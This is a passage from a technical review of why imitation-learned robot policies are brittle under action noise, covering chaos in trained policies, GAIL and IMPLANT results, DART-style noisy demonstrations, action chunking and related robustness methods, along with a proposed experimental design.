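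### Chaotic motion in trained policies

Unstable training would matter for a noise test if it left behind a policy that magnifies disturbances. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this magnification in policies trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward. They ran each policy from two almost identical states and calculated the Lyapunov exponent,

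$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\hat s_0 \to s_0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|},$$

where $s_t$ and $\hat s_t$ are the states of the two runs after $t$ steps. A negative exponent means that the runs converge, and a positive one means that they separate exponentially. The earlier imitator whose deviation grew by 5% a step has an exponent of 0.049. A robot's limbs and speeds have limits, so the separation eventually stops growing. The motion is then called chaotic: it stays within bounds but becomes unpredictable.

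Young and Pugeault trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms: SAC, the related method TD3, and Dreamer V3, which learns a world model and trains the policy on its predictions. With SAC and TD3, disturbances died out on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the four tasks with a walking or running robot. In one SAC example, tilting a walker's torso by 0.0005° led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps.

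Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3. The world model predicts three possible futures from the same state, and the policy loses reward in proportion to how much they differ. The table compares the original and penalised policies, including their performance with noisy observations. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Return, original | Exponent, original | Return, penalised | Exponent, penalised | Effect of penalty under observation noise |
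|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | 881 | −0.028 | Not reported |
| Pole, balance | 979 | 0.025 | 971 | 0.023 | Better |
| Pole, swing up | 781 | 0.015 | 866 | 0.024 | Better |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 0.169 | 962 | 0.065 | Similar |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 0.161 | 951 | 0.141 | Better |
| Walker, run | 646 | 0.135 | 698 | 0.111 | Better |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 0.034 | 675 | 0.028 | Similar |

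The standing walker has a nearly perfect return but an exponent of 0.169, at which a deviation grows by 18% a step and a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 in about 55 steps. A policy can therefore score well without noise even though its motion is chaotic. But the exponent is a poor predictor of how much noise will lower the score. The penalty reduced the exponent most on the standing walker, where the score under noise hardly changed. Two runs can separate widely and still both count as standing. On the pole swing-up, the penalty raised the exponent, yet the score under noise improved.

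Young and Pugeault disturbed states and observations rather than actions. An action impulse also changes the next state, so the growth they measured should apply to it too, but their noise scores may not carry over to action noise. The controllers created the chaos, since the exponent was zero when no controller was acting. But the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because a clone or a hand-written program that made the same robot walk might create just as much chaos.

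A behavioural clone could inherit chaos from reinforcement learning through its demonstrations. In most simulated experiments on GAIL, the "expert" is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, often with SAC. If that expert magnifies disturbances, an accurate copy will too, even if the copying process is stable. Comparing the imitator with its expert under the same noise would show whether both magnify disturbances.

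### Planning with GAIL's reward

The planner that Qi and colleagues added to GAIL offers a test of their claim that GAIL's policies fall short of what the learned reward permits. The combined method, IMPLANT, keeps the classifier after training. At each step, the trained policy proposes $B$ candidate actions. A simulator plays out $H$ steps after each one, with the policy choosing the later actions, and scores the result as

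$$\hat R = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_\phi(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^H V_\psi(s_H).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the classifier's reward, $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards, and $V_\psi$ is a network's estimate of the reward still to come. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score, then plans again from the state it reaches. On Hopper and Walker2d, $B$ is 20 and $H$ is 50, so every real action requires 1,000 simulated steps.

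The table gives average returns over five training runs, with motor noise in the test but not in the planner's simulator.

| Task | Method | Clean | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | GAIL | 3506 | 2572 | 1360 | 598 | 252 |
| Hopper | IMPLANT | 3633 | 3209 | 1764 | 596 | 269 |
| HalfCheetah | GAIL | 4059 | 3722 | 2960 | 1134 | −413 |
| HalfCheetah | IMPLANT | 5240 | 4317 | 3259 | 1182 | −416 |
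| Walker2d | GAIL | 3847 | 3603 | 2626 | 608 | 185 |
| Walker2d | IMPLANT | 4403 | 3666 | 2816 | 596 | 214 |

Planning raised the clean return by 29% on HalfCheetah and 14% on Walker2d, which supports the claim. IMPLANT also had a higher average return than GAIL on every task at $\sigma = 0.1$ and $0.2$, but it did not consistently lose less return to noise. At $\sigma = 0.1$, it lost 424 points on Hopper, while GAIL lost 934. However, it lost more than GAIL on HalfCheetah (923 points versus 337) and Walker2d (737 versus 244). On those two tasks, IMPLANT stayed ahead under noise only because it had a larger lead in clean runs.

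Even the Hopper result can't be attributed to the reinforcement-learning step alone, because planning uses a simulator at test time to predict the consequences of each action, and GAIL has no simulator at that stage. Planning could compensate for a fragile policy regardless of what made it fragile. The simulator's predictions are also based on the robot executing every action exactly, so the planner may choose movements that leave little margin for error, which could explain the larger losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

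The simulator and the classifier were not enough to perform well without GAIL's policy. When Qi and colleagues replaced that policy with random actions inside the planner, the clean returns were 319 on Hopper, −284 on HalfCheetah and 2 on Walker2d. A more direct test of whether training stopped too early would be to freeze the finished classifier and continue reinforcement learning against it, without a planner. If both the true clean return and the return under noise rose, incomplete optimisation would be a plausible cause of the brittleness.

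Qi and colleagues also tested PWIL, an imitation method that uses reinforcement learning without an adversarial classifier. On Hopper, its return fell from 3,552 in clean runs to 2,189 at $\sigma = 0.1$, so it kept 62% of its clean return, compared with 73% for GAIL. This gives no support to the idea that removing the classifier solves the problem, though with five runs and a spread of more than 1,000 points, it doesn't establish that PWIL is more brittle than GAIL.

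The task made a larger difference than the choice between these two methods. In another test, Qi and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 directly to the robot's next state. GAIL kept 39% of its noise-free return on Hopper, 54% on Walker2d and 95% on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah probably lost less because a fall doesn't end the episode, as it does on Hopper and Walker2d.

### Optimising a learned reward again under noise

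A learned reward may still be useful when the policy trained on it fails. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) tested this in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's goal from demonstrations and then trains a policy for that goal. Their method, RHIRL, learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. It simulates many short action sequences, gives more weight to those with lower cost, and adjusts the cost until the weighted sequences visit the same states as the expert. RHIRL keeps the cost of a state separate from the cost of an action, so that the state cost need not change when the noise does.

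Xu and colleagues learned a cost in an environment without noise, then used it to train a new policy in a noisy one. They did the same with f-IRL, an existing method. They tested GAIL's trained policy in the noisy environment without retraining it. In a separate experiment, they trained GAIL at each noise level on demonstrations recorded with the same noise. The table gives each return as a percentage of the expert's return without noise, first for runs without noise and then for noise with a variance of 0.2 and 0.5 (standard deviations of about 0.45 and 0.71).

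| Controller | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 / 98 / 90 | 100 / 90 / 72 | 100 / 57 / 4 |
| RHIRL, retrained under noise | 95 / 80 / 67 | 99 / 80 / 69 | 86 / 55 / 15 |
| f-IRL, retrained under noise | 96 / 65 / 62 | 99 / 60 / 22 | 87 / 35 / 8 |
| GAIL, trained without noise | 82 / 7 / 6 | 50 / 2 / 2 | 48 / 0 / 0 |
| GAIL, trained with noise | – / 49 / 22 | – / 58 / 37 | – / 23 / 0 |

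RHIRL's lead over the unchanged GAIL policy doesn't compare the two methods fairly, because RHIRL's policy had trained under the test noise and GAIL's had not. The two rows for GAIL are a more informative comparison. At a variance of 0.2, training with noise raised GAIL's score from 7% to 49% on Hopper and from 2% to 58% on Walker2d. Both versions used reinforcement learning, so that step alone can't explain why the policies that had never faced such noise in training failed almost completely. The noisy demonstrations may also have helped the policies trained with noise.

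At the lower noise level on Hopper, the expert lost 2 points and the unchanged GAIL policy lost 75, an excess loss of 73 points. This comparison assumes that the same expert controller produced both of the expert's scores. The Ant results suggest that it did, because RHIRL's retrained policy beat the expert at the higher noise level, which would be surprising if the expert had also been retrained.

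AIRL, an adversarial method that recovers a reward, scored 0% on Walker2d without noise, but when Xu and colleagues trained new policies on that reward under noise, the policies scored 28% and 36%. A useless reward should not have produced better policies in a harder environment, so the 0% was probably a failure of policy training rather than of the learned reward.

### What practice in the environment adds

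Reinforcement learning can also make an imitator more robust, because the imitator trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. A clone could not learn from the one-dimensional robot's demonstrations how firmly to steer back to the line. A GAIL policy explores during training, and if it steered weakly, exploration noise would carry the robot far from the line. The expert never visits those states in the demonstrations, so the classifier gives them almost no reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens the steering.

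By practicing, the imitator can learn to keep a safety margin that the expert didn't need. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) describe a corridor with three rows in which the agent earns reward for staying in the top two. The expert always walks along the middle row. Suppose the imitator has a 10% chance of stepping down at its second move, and never moves back up if it does. If it copies the expert's first move, it loses an average of 9.9 points in an episode of 100 steps ($0.1 \times 99$). If it learns from rollouts that it tends to slip, it can move up at the first step instead, so that a slip takes it only to the middle row and it loses no reward.

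Swamy and colleagues conclude that methods with rollouts do not suffer from compounding errors, because they cannot end up in unexpected states at test time. This assumes that the test resembles training. Added action noise breaks that assumption if it is stronger than the exploration noise used in training, or of a different kind, such as a constant bias.

Their experiments show how hard this is to test. With 25 demonstrations, a simple clone already matched the expert on the simulated walking tasks, so Swamy and colleagues made the tasks harder by replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones. The interactive methods apparently trained in this noisy environment, while the clone learned from clean demonstrations. Any advantage over the clone could therefore come from practising with the test noise rather than from interaction in general. After reinforcement learning, the navigation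 agent discussed earlier also took shorter routes under noise than the imitator it started from.

### Reducing the dependence on reinforcement learning

If the moving reward causes most of the trouble, a fixed one should help. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, gives the imitator a reward of 1 for any state and action that appear in the demonstrations and 0 for everything else. For continuous actions, the reward falls with the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair:

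$$r(s,a) = 1 - \min_{(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} \big\|(s,a)-(s',a')\big\|^2.$$

Training the imitator then takes one ordinary run of reinforcement learning and no classifier. It still encourages the imitator to recover from a push, because returning to the demonstrated path earns reward later.

Ciosek proved that the imitator's average reward per step comes within $\eta$ of the expert's with probability at least $1-\delta$, given at least

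$$N = \max\left\{800\,|S|,\ 450\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}\right\}\frac{\tau^3}{\eta^2}$$

demonstrated steps, where $|S|$ is the number of possible states and $\tau$ measures how long the expert takes to forget where it started. The requirement is far from practical. With 100 states, $\tau = 10$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it comes to 8 billion steps. The proof also requires a deterministic expert. A fixed reward always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time, so it can't force the imitator to copy an expert that turns left on half its visits and right on the others.

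On four simulated robots, Ciosek's method did about as well as GAIL while using far fewer demonstrations than the proof requires. On Hopper, training took 99 minutes instead of 214. But not every fixed reward is reliable. RED, an earlier method, trains a network on the demonstrations and gives less reward where the network's predictions are poor. When Wang and colleagues supplied only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, RED scored 1,057 on Hopper, while GAIL scored 3,827. On Humanoid, RED consistently learned a gait that never crashed but was mediocre.

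Wang and colleagues got better results by multiplying RED's reward by the classifier's output. The classifier still guides exploration, while RED's factor reduces the reward where there are too few demonstrations to trust it. On Humanoid, the best policy averaged 10,590 with a standard deviation of 52, compared with 3,113 for GAIL.

Reinforcement learning also wastes effort exploring states the expert would never visit. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that has a reward at only one leaf. In a binary tree with 20 levels, the learner may have to search about a million leaves, and it may have to start again if the classifier moves the reward to another leaf. Swamy and colleagues avoid much of this search by starting some practice runs from states in the demonstrations. If every run starts from these states, the number of interactions grows only polynomially with the length of the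 episode, but the performance lost to the imitator's errors can again grow with the square of that length. Their method, FILTER, therefore mixes these starts with ordinary ones. It outperformed both a standard adversarial method and cloning on four of five tasks, with ten training runs each.

Few physical robots can be placed in an arbitrary state mid-movement. Ren and colleagues instead mix the expert's recorded steps with the learner's own when training the network that estimates future reward. They prove that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the sequence of rewards it meets, rather than find the best policy for each. Both versions of their method learned from fewer interactions than FILTER and several other methods. Orsini and colleagues had found only very small gains from reusing expert data, and on Humanoid even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's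 own hurt performance. Given these mixed results, how an algorithm uses expert data may matter more than whether it uses any.

These methods make training faster or more consistent. Except for FILTER's experiments with random actions, their evaluations don't show whether the finished policies withstand noise better.

### A test that separates the causes

To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, a tester could train three imitators on the same demonstrations: a behavioural clone, a fixed-reward imitator such as Ciosek's, and a GAIL policy. All three would use the same type of policy network and be tested from the same starting states and with the same noise sequences as the expert. None would train with the test noise. There should be enough demonstrations for the clone to match the other two in runs without noise, unlike in Qi and colleagues' experiment, where the clones were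 too weak to show a meaningful loss of performance.

| Result under identical noise | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three lose about as much as the expert | The task is hard, or the expert's own fragility has been copied |
| All three lose more than the expert, by similar amounts | Imitation from limited demonstrations is the main cause |
| Only GAIL loses more than the clone | The moving reward adds fragility |
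| GAIL and the fixed-reward imitator both lose more than the clone | The reinforcement-learning step adds fragility |
| GAIL and the fixed-reward imitator both lose less than the clone | Practice in the environment teaches recovery |

Repeating the comparison with human demonstrations would show whether the imitators had inherited their sensitivity to noise from an expert trained by reinforcement learning. The tester should also record how much exploration noise each policy was trained with. If the GAIL policy explored with noise of 0.3 and the fixed-reward imitator with 0.01, a difference between them at $\sigma = 0.2$ might be due to the exploration noise rather than the classifier.

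The comparison needs more training runs than most studies have used. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier example, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods with 80% probability takes about 23 seeds per method. With five seeds per method, the difference would have to be about 11 points to be detected with the same probability. At the training times Ciosek reports for Hopper, 23 runs each of GAIL and the fixed-reward method would take five days on one machine, and training the clones would take less than ten minutes in total.

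With that many policies, the tester could also check whether unstable training leads to fragile policies. For each GAIL run, they would measure how much the return without noise varied over the last checkpoints and how much return the final policy lost under noise. With 23 runs, a correlation above about 0.41 would be statistically significant. Runs that failed to learn need separate treatment, because their small losses would make the least stable training appear to produce the most robust policies.

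## Training imitators to recover from disturbances

The remedy for a failed noise test depends on the cause. If the expert's performance drops about as much under the same noise, more demonstrations from that expert are unlikely to help. If deviations shrink after an impulse but the policy reacts too late, executing fewer actions per observation may be enough. If deviations keep growing, the policy has never learned the right response and needs retraining, usually on data that include that response.

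Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger as one way to collect such data. The imitator acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and the imitator trains again on the enlarged data set. *DART* lists three drawbacks: people find the labelling tedious, a half-trained robot may enter dangerous states, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computing time. It proposes leaving the expert in control and disturbing the expert's actions.

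### How DART records corrections

DART repeats four steps:

1. The expert performs several demonstrations while a program adds Gaussian noise to every action. The robot executes $a_t + \varepsilon_t$, but the recording keeps $a_t$, the action the expert intended.
2. A policy trains on all the recordings so far by behavioural cloning.
3. The program compares the policy's predictions with the expert's recorded actions and measures the size and direction of the errors.
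4. It sets the noise for the next batch of demonstrations to resemble those errors.

The one-dimensional robot described earlier shows why adding disturbances to demonstrations helps. Without noise, its demonstrations fit both the expert's rule $-0.7x$ and the weak rule $-0.15x$. A single disturbance of 0.01 adds a state of 0.01, where the expert's action is −0.007. The weak rule predicts −0.0015 for that state, so it no longer fits the data.

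For step 3, let $e_t$ be the difference between the policy's action and the expert's at step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration. The program estimates the covariance of the errors and rescales it:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} e_t e_t^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$, is the average squared error per step, summed over the action's components. $\alpha$ is the engineer's guess at the final policy's total squared error over an episode. Suppose a policy has uncorrelated errors in two components, typically 0.10 in one and 0.02 in the other. Over 100 steps, the total squared error is 1.04. If the engineer expects this total to triple when the robot acts on its own, the new noise has standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.035. For discrete actions, the program sets the probability of a random action to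 the share of steps on which the policy and the expert disagree.

The noise should match the errors of the final policy, which doesn't exist until the data have been collected. DART therefore estimates the errors from the current policy and updates the noise as training proceeds. In its simulations, it estimated them on demonstrations held out from training, since errors on the training data would be too small.

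The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than the intuition. It bounds the difference between the policy's error on the noisy demonstrations and its error in its own rollouts by $T\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Without noise, $D$ is infinite whenever the policy makes mistakes, and the paper argues that Gaussian noise makes it finite. The same argument holds for Gaussian noise of any size, so it gives no reason to prefer noise fitted to the policy's errors.

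### DART's results in simulation and on a robot

In the simulated tests, the Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid robots had to move forwards. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitators received only 50 recorded steps from each demonstration. DART did as well as DAgger on all four robots, while plain cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert.

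In *DART*, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every component performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. The paper takes this as evidence that the noise needs fitting, but a second experiment in its appendix suggests that the noise was too large. There, noise with randomly chosen directions matched DART when its total variance was 0.5, but much smaller or larger totals could cause far higher errors. The unfitted noise had a total variance of 3 on Hopper and 17 on Humanoid, 6 and 34 times the level that worked. The size of the noise therefore seems to matter more than its direction, but the engineer still has to find the right size, and fitting is one way to do so.

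The physical test used a Toyota robot that had to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other groceries aside. Four people with robotics experience each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more for each method. An episode counted as a success once the robot had identified the bottle and cleared a path to it, since a fixed motion plan then did the grasping. Each policy had 20 trials, or 80 per method. The success rate was 49% for plain cloning, 79% for DART with $\alpha$ set to three times the measured error, and 72% for DART with six times. If the trials are independent, the 30-point gain over plain cloning is about four standard errors, while the difference between the two noise levels is about one. The larger noise may have been too strong for the demonstrators, but chance could also explain the lower success rate.

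Neither experiment added action noise to the finished policies, so the results do not measure brittleness. Recorded corrections did improve ordinary performance, probably by helping the robots recover from their own mistakes.

### Tasks with several correct actions

DART assumes that the expert has one correct action in each state, but a person sweeping two objects off a table can start with either. Suppose moving toward the left object is an action of −1, moving toward the right one is +1, and the expert chooses each half the time. A policy that predicts a single action learns the average, 0, and heads for the space between the objects. Its error has a standard deviation of 1, so DART would add noise of that size even though the expert's movements are precise.

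In *Bayesian Disturbance Injection*, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) used a policy made of several functions, each representing one way of doing the task. The functions are Gaussian processes, flexible curves with an estimate of their own uncertainty. The program works out how many functions it needs, up to five, and which recorded steps belong to each. It then measures errors from the matching function instead of from the average, and uses them to set the noise for the next demonstrations.

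The idea was tested on a physical arm that swept two objects off a table, using ten demonstrations from a person. The results table gives success rates over 100 test trials.

| Policy | Demonstrations without noise | Demonstrations with fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| One action per state | 7% | 18% |
| Several possible actions | 51% | 91% |

Noise added 11 points on its own and 40 when the policy could represent both choices. In a simulated version with two boxes, the more flexible policy earned 58% of the expert's score without noise and 92% with it. With three boxes, the figures were 71% and 90%. In the physical demonstrations, the objects started in one half of a circle, but in the tests they could start anywhere in the circle. Oh and colleagues therefore tested recovery from unfamiliar layouts, not from action noise.

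### A guarantee for noisy imitators

*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* explains mathematically why noise makes imitation easier. Suppose the expert chooses the action 0.50 and the imitator chooses 0.51. Without noise, a sensitive environment may respond quite differently to these actions. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the distributions of executed actions overlap by at least 95%, so the environment receives nearly the same mix of actions from both.

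For a deterministic expert and imitator that both act with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is

$$J_{\text{ref}}(\sigma) - J_{\text{im}}(\sigma) \le \frac{Q_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)-\pi_{\text{im}}(s)\big\|.$$

Here $J$ is the return with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest return the imitator could collect from any state and action. The average on the right covers the states the noisy expert visits, so the demonstrations must contain noise. Halving the average difference between the two policies' actions halves the limit, however irregular the environment is.

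Without noise, the paper's general limit is proportional to $\epsilon^{\kappa}$, where $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between the actions. The exponent $\kappa$ must be below $-\ln\gamma/\ln(L_p(1+L_\pi))$ when that ratio is less than 1. The constants $L_p$ and $L_\pi$ cap how strongly the next state and the imitator's action can respond to a change. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_p(1+L_\pi) = 1.2$, the exponent must be below about 0.055. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.01 then lowers the limit by at most about 22%, whereas the same reduction lowers it by 99% with noise.

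The inequality compares a noisy imitator with a noisy expert. Comparing the noisy imitator with the *clean* expert would require adding the expert's own loss from noise to the right-hand side. The inequality is still useful for a noise test as it is, because the excess loss equals the expert's lead under noise minus its lead in clean runs. If the test uses the same noise as the demonstrations, and the expert is at least as good as the imitator in clean runs, the right-hand side also limits the excess loss.

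The limit is loose in practice. With rewards of at most 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is 100,000 times the average action error, while the largest possible return is 100. It is therefore informative only if that error is below 0.001. It also covers only one kind and amount of noise, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with Gaussian noise will cope with a constant bias.

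### Why noisy demonstrations need clean ones beside them

Most engineers also want a robot to work well without added noise. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of action chunking was discussed earlier, show that training only on noisy demonstrations can leave an error in runs without noise. In their example, taking action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $x + a$, and the expert chooses $a = -x$. Without noise, an expert that starts at a distance of 1 from zero reaches zero in one step and stays there.

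With noise, the expert cancels the current state but the noise immediately creates a new one, so each later state is simply the latest disturbance. If the state has many dimensions, random disturbances nearly all have about the same length, because large and small components average out. The recorded states then lie on a shell at a distance of about $\sigma$ from zero, with hardly any inside it. (In one dimension, ordinary noise would often land near zero and the problem would disappear.)

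An imitator can match the expert perfectly on that shell and still act wrongly at the centre. If the slope of its response changes at a rate of at most $C$, and it agrees with the expert at every distance beyond $\sigma/2$, its action at zero can be wrong by up to $C\sigma^2/16$. With $C = 1$, that is 0.0025 for $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.01 for $\sigma = 0.4$. In a clean run, the imitator reaches zero exactly as the expert does, then takes this wrong action and moves away. Its deviation grows in proportion to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the squared error that Zhang and colleagues use in their theorems grows with $\sigma^4$. Adding more demonstrations with noise does not help, because they all miss the centre, but a single clean demonstration shows what the expert does there.

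Mixing clean and noisy demonstrations also changes the best noise level $\sigma$. Let $q$ be the policy's prediction error on the recordings. For noisy demonstrations alone, one limit on the squared error is proportional to $q/\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$ when the remaining constants are set to 1. Larger noise shows the expert's corrections more clearly but increases the error at the centre. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the limit is lowest at $\sigma = 0.03$, where it is 0.002. If half the demonstrations are clean, the second term disappears, so the noise can be as large as the smoothness of the policy and the system allows. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the limit is then about 0.00001, nearly 200 times lower.

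The full result for the mixture is that the squared error over an episode grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, even if the system is unstable without the expert. This holds if the expert recovers from disturbances and the system and policy are smooth. It is consistent with the finding that exponential growth may be unavoidable in such systems, because that finding assumes that the learner sees only the expert's undisturbed behaviour.

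Simple noise works because it enters the system through the actions, as the imitator's own mistakes do. The recorded data therefore varies most in the directions where mistakes spread furthest. If the expert reduces deviations by 10% a step in one direction and by 90% in another, noise of size $\sigma$ in each direction spreads the recorded states by $2.3\sigma$ in the first and $1.0\sigma$ in the second.

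### Experiments with noise injected once

Zhang and colleagues tested this recipe on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, adding noise to half of the demonstrations. Unlike DART, their method used noise chosen in advance and collected all the data in one round. They trained five policies per setting and ran each for 100 episodes of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with large enough noise did much better than plain cloning and matched DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, the method was more reliable than either, perhaps because DAgger collected data with poor early policies and DART shaped its noise too aggressively.

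This seems to conflict with DART's finding that noise of equal size in every direction does badly, but the DART study used much more noise. Its unfitted noise had a total variance of 6, while the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues used on HalfCheetah had a total variance of 1, or a standard deviation of about 0.4 per component.

The training label had to be the intended action. Imitators trained on the executed, noisy actions failed badly at the highest noise level, while those trained on the intended actions improved. Once there were enough noisy demonstrations, changing the share of clean ones made only a marginal difference, so the error at the centre appears to be small on HalfCheetah.

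The largest noise level for Humanoid was the one at which the expert's demonstrations would yield only 80% of the maximum number of steps, since a fall ends the episode. An engineer could use the same rule with another robot. A human demonstrator may need a lower limit, since people change how they act when noise disturbs the controls. As in the earlier studies, the reported scores come from runs without added action noise.

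### When to execute actions in blocks

For systems that settle down by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend executing actions in blocks, which requires no new demonstrations. Suppose the next state is $0.8x + a$, so a deviation shrinks by 20% a step if nobody acts, but the imitator wrongly responds to it with $a = 0.3x$. If the imitator observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by 10% a step. If it instead plans a block of actions, and predicts that the first will bring the state to zero, it plans zeros for the rest. The deviation then grows by 10% at the first step and shrinks by 20% at each later one. A block of two steps reduces it by 12%, and a block of five by 55%.

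The blocks don't have to be very long. In the same system, a response that triples the deviation needs a block of six steps, and one that multiplies it by 30 needs 17. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with sufficiently long blocks, the squared error over an episode stays within a constant multiple of the prediction error, however long the episode is. Their result also requires the policy to come from a plan that would be stable under the dynamics it assumes, even if those dynamics are wrong. Ordinary training software doesn't enforce this condition, and they didn't enforce it in their experiments.

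In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to hang up a tool by executing actions in blocks, without new observations within a block. The demonstrator was deterministic and saw the complete state, which rules out two common explanations for the success of blocks: that they handle hidden information or that they handle inconsistent demonstrators. For a policy trained to predict a given number of actions, executing slightly more of them at a time improved success drastically, up to a point. Very long blocks did worse, since 32 actions at 20 per second leave the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds. Predicting many actions but executing only one brought much less benefit. Adding noise to half of the 50 demonstrations also helped on this task, but with long blocks it can confuse training, because the later actions in a block respond to disturbances that the first observation could not show.

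Blocks of actions worked very badly on HalfCheetah, where no low-level controller steadies the robot, because deviations can grow between observations. In the one-dimensional robot, they grow by 20% a step without control, so a disturbance just after an observation is 2.5 times as large five steps later. Blocks are much better suited to a robot arm that follows target positions. An arm that receives *displacements* from its current position is an intermediate case, because an uncorrected error neither grows nor shrinks. The theorem does not cover that case. Before lengthening the blocks, an engineer can apply an impulse, hold the planned actions fixed and check whether the deviation shrinks by itself.

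### Other ways to make a policy robust

A developer who can change the simulator can train a policy in several versions of it. RIME, an adversarial imitation method from 2022, uses experts from environments with different dynamics, such as mass or gravity, and trains one policy to imitate them all. This suits a robot whose load or friction will change, but a policy that copes with a heavier body has not necessarily learned to correct a random error in its commands.

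In their 2023 work on generative behavioural cloning, Block and colleagues add noise to the policy's *input*, both in training and when the robot runs. Two slightly different states then produce largely overlapping noisy inputs, so the policy's distribution of actions changes only gradually between them. Noise on actions provides the same smoothing in the guarantee above, but noise on the input makes the policy act on less accurate observations.

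Memarian and colleagues instead made GAIL smoother by penalising large changes in its networks' output between nearby states. The penalty protects against false readings, but it can make recovery from action noise worse. The one-dimensional robot's response to a deviation must be at least a fifth as large as the deviation, or the deviation will grow. A penalty that kept the response smaller than that would stop an otherwise good controller from recovering.

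*Perturbot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data of the VLA π0.5 because such policies often act on familiar cues instead of evidence. For example, a policy may lift the gripper even when it has closed on nothing, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows. Noise can make the gripper miss, so the same mistake could turn a small action error into a failed task. The method adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, writes more detailed instructions, and cuts recordings of random or failed movements into segments labelled with what the robot actually did.

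In 50 real-robot pick-and-place cases, the method raised success from 42% to 84%. In a separate test, the policy's failures after empty grasps fell from 82% to 44% with the relabelled segments alone and to 24% with all three parts. A control that blanked out inputs or added noise to them left these failures at 82%. Liu and colleagues caution that relabelling doesn't by itself teach recovery. If no recording shows the gripper reopening for a second attempt, relabelling cannot create one. An expert who demonstrates under action noise would supply such recordings whenever the noise causes a miss.

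They also propose a score that reveals this fault without running the robot. It compares the policy's predictions before and after edits to the input. Let $S$ be the share of a required change in action that the policy makes, and $R$ the relative size of its response to edits that should make no difference. The score is

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)},$$

so a policy that ignores its input gets zero. For edits such as a grasp that closed on nothing, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.53.

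The table sets out what each approach costs and what its developers tested it against.

| Approach | Main cost | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|
| DART | Noisy demonstrations and repeated retraining | Ordinary runs, cluttered cupboard |
| Bayesian disturbance injection | The same, and a policy built from Gaussian processes | New starting positions |
| Noise injected once | Noisy demonstrations, noise level chosen in advance | Ordinary runs |
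| Blocks of actions | Later corrections, stable system required | Ordinary runs |
| RIME | Experts and practice in several environments | Changed dynamics |
| Noise on the policy's input | Less accurate observations | Noise on the input |
| Smoothness penalty for GAIL | Extra training term, possibly weaker corrections | Corrupted observations |
| Perturbot | Edited images, detailed captions, recorded failures | Distracting objects, changed instructions, empty grasps |

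None of the conditions in the last column adds random noise to the actions. The two RobustVLA methods and the IMPLANT planner were tested with such noise and showed the modest or uneven gains described earlier. An engineer who adopts any approach in the table still has to measure its effect on brittleness.

### Retesting with unfamiliar noise

A policy retrained with noise may have learned to recover in general, or only to handle the noise in its training data. To find out, the engineer has to reserve some types and levels of noise for testing before training begins. If the demonstrations contain Gaussian noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$, the new test could include that noise, Gaussian noise at 0.2, a constant bias and a delay of one step. The test should include different types of disturbance because, as the RoboStress results showed, training with Gaussian noise can make a policy worse at handling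 a heavy payload.

The comparison also needs a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without noise, because extra data alone can improve a policy. Both policies should run from the same new starting states, with and without disturbances. Suppose the ordinary policy loses 25 points under the noise used in training, while the noise-trained policy loses 8. Under the stronger Gaussian noise they lose 48 and 35, under the bias 24 and 22, and under the delay 20 and 27. The noise-trained policy has learned to correct random errors, and part of that skill carries over to larger ones. It has gained almost nothing against a constant error, and delay may now hurt it more.

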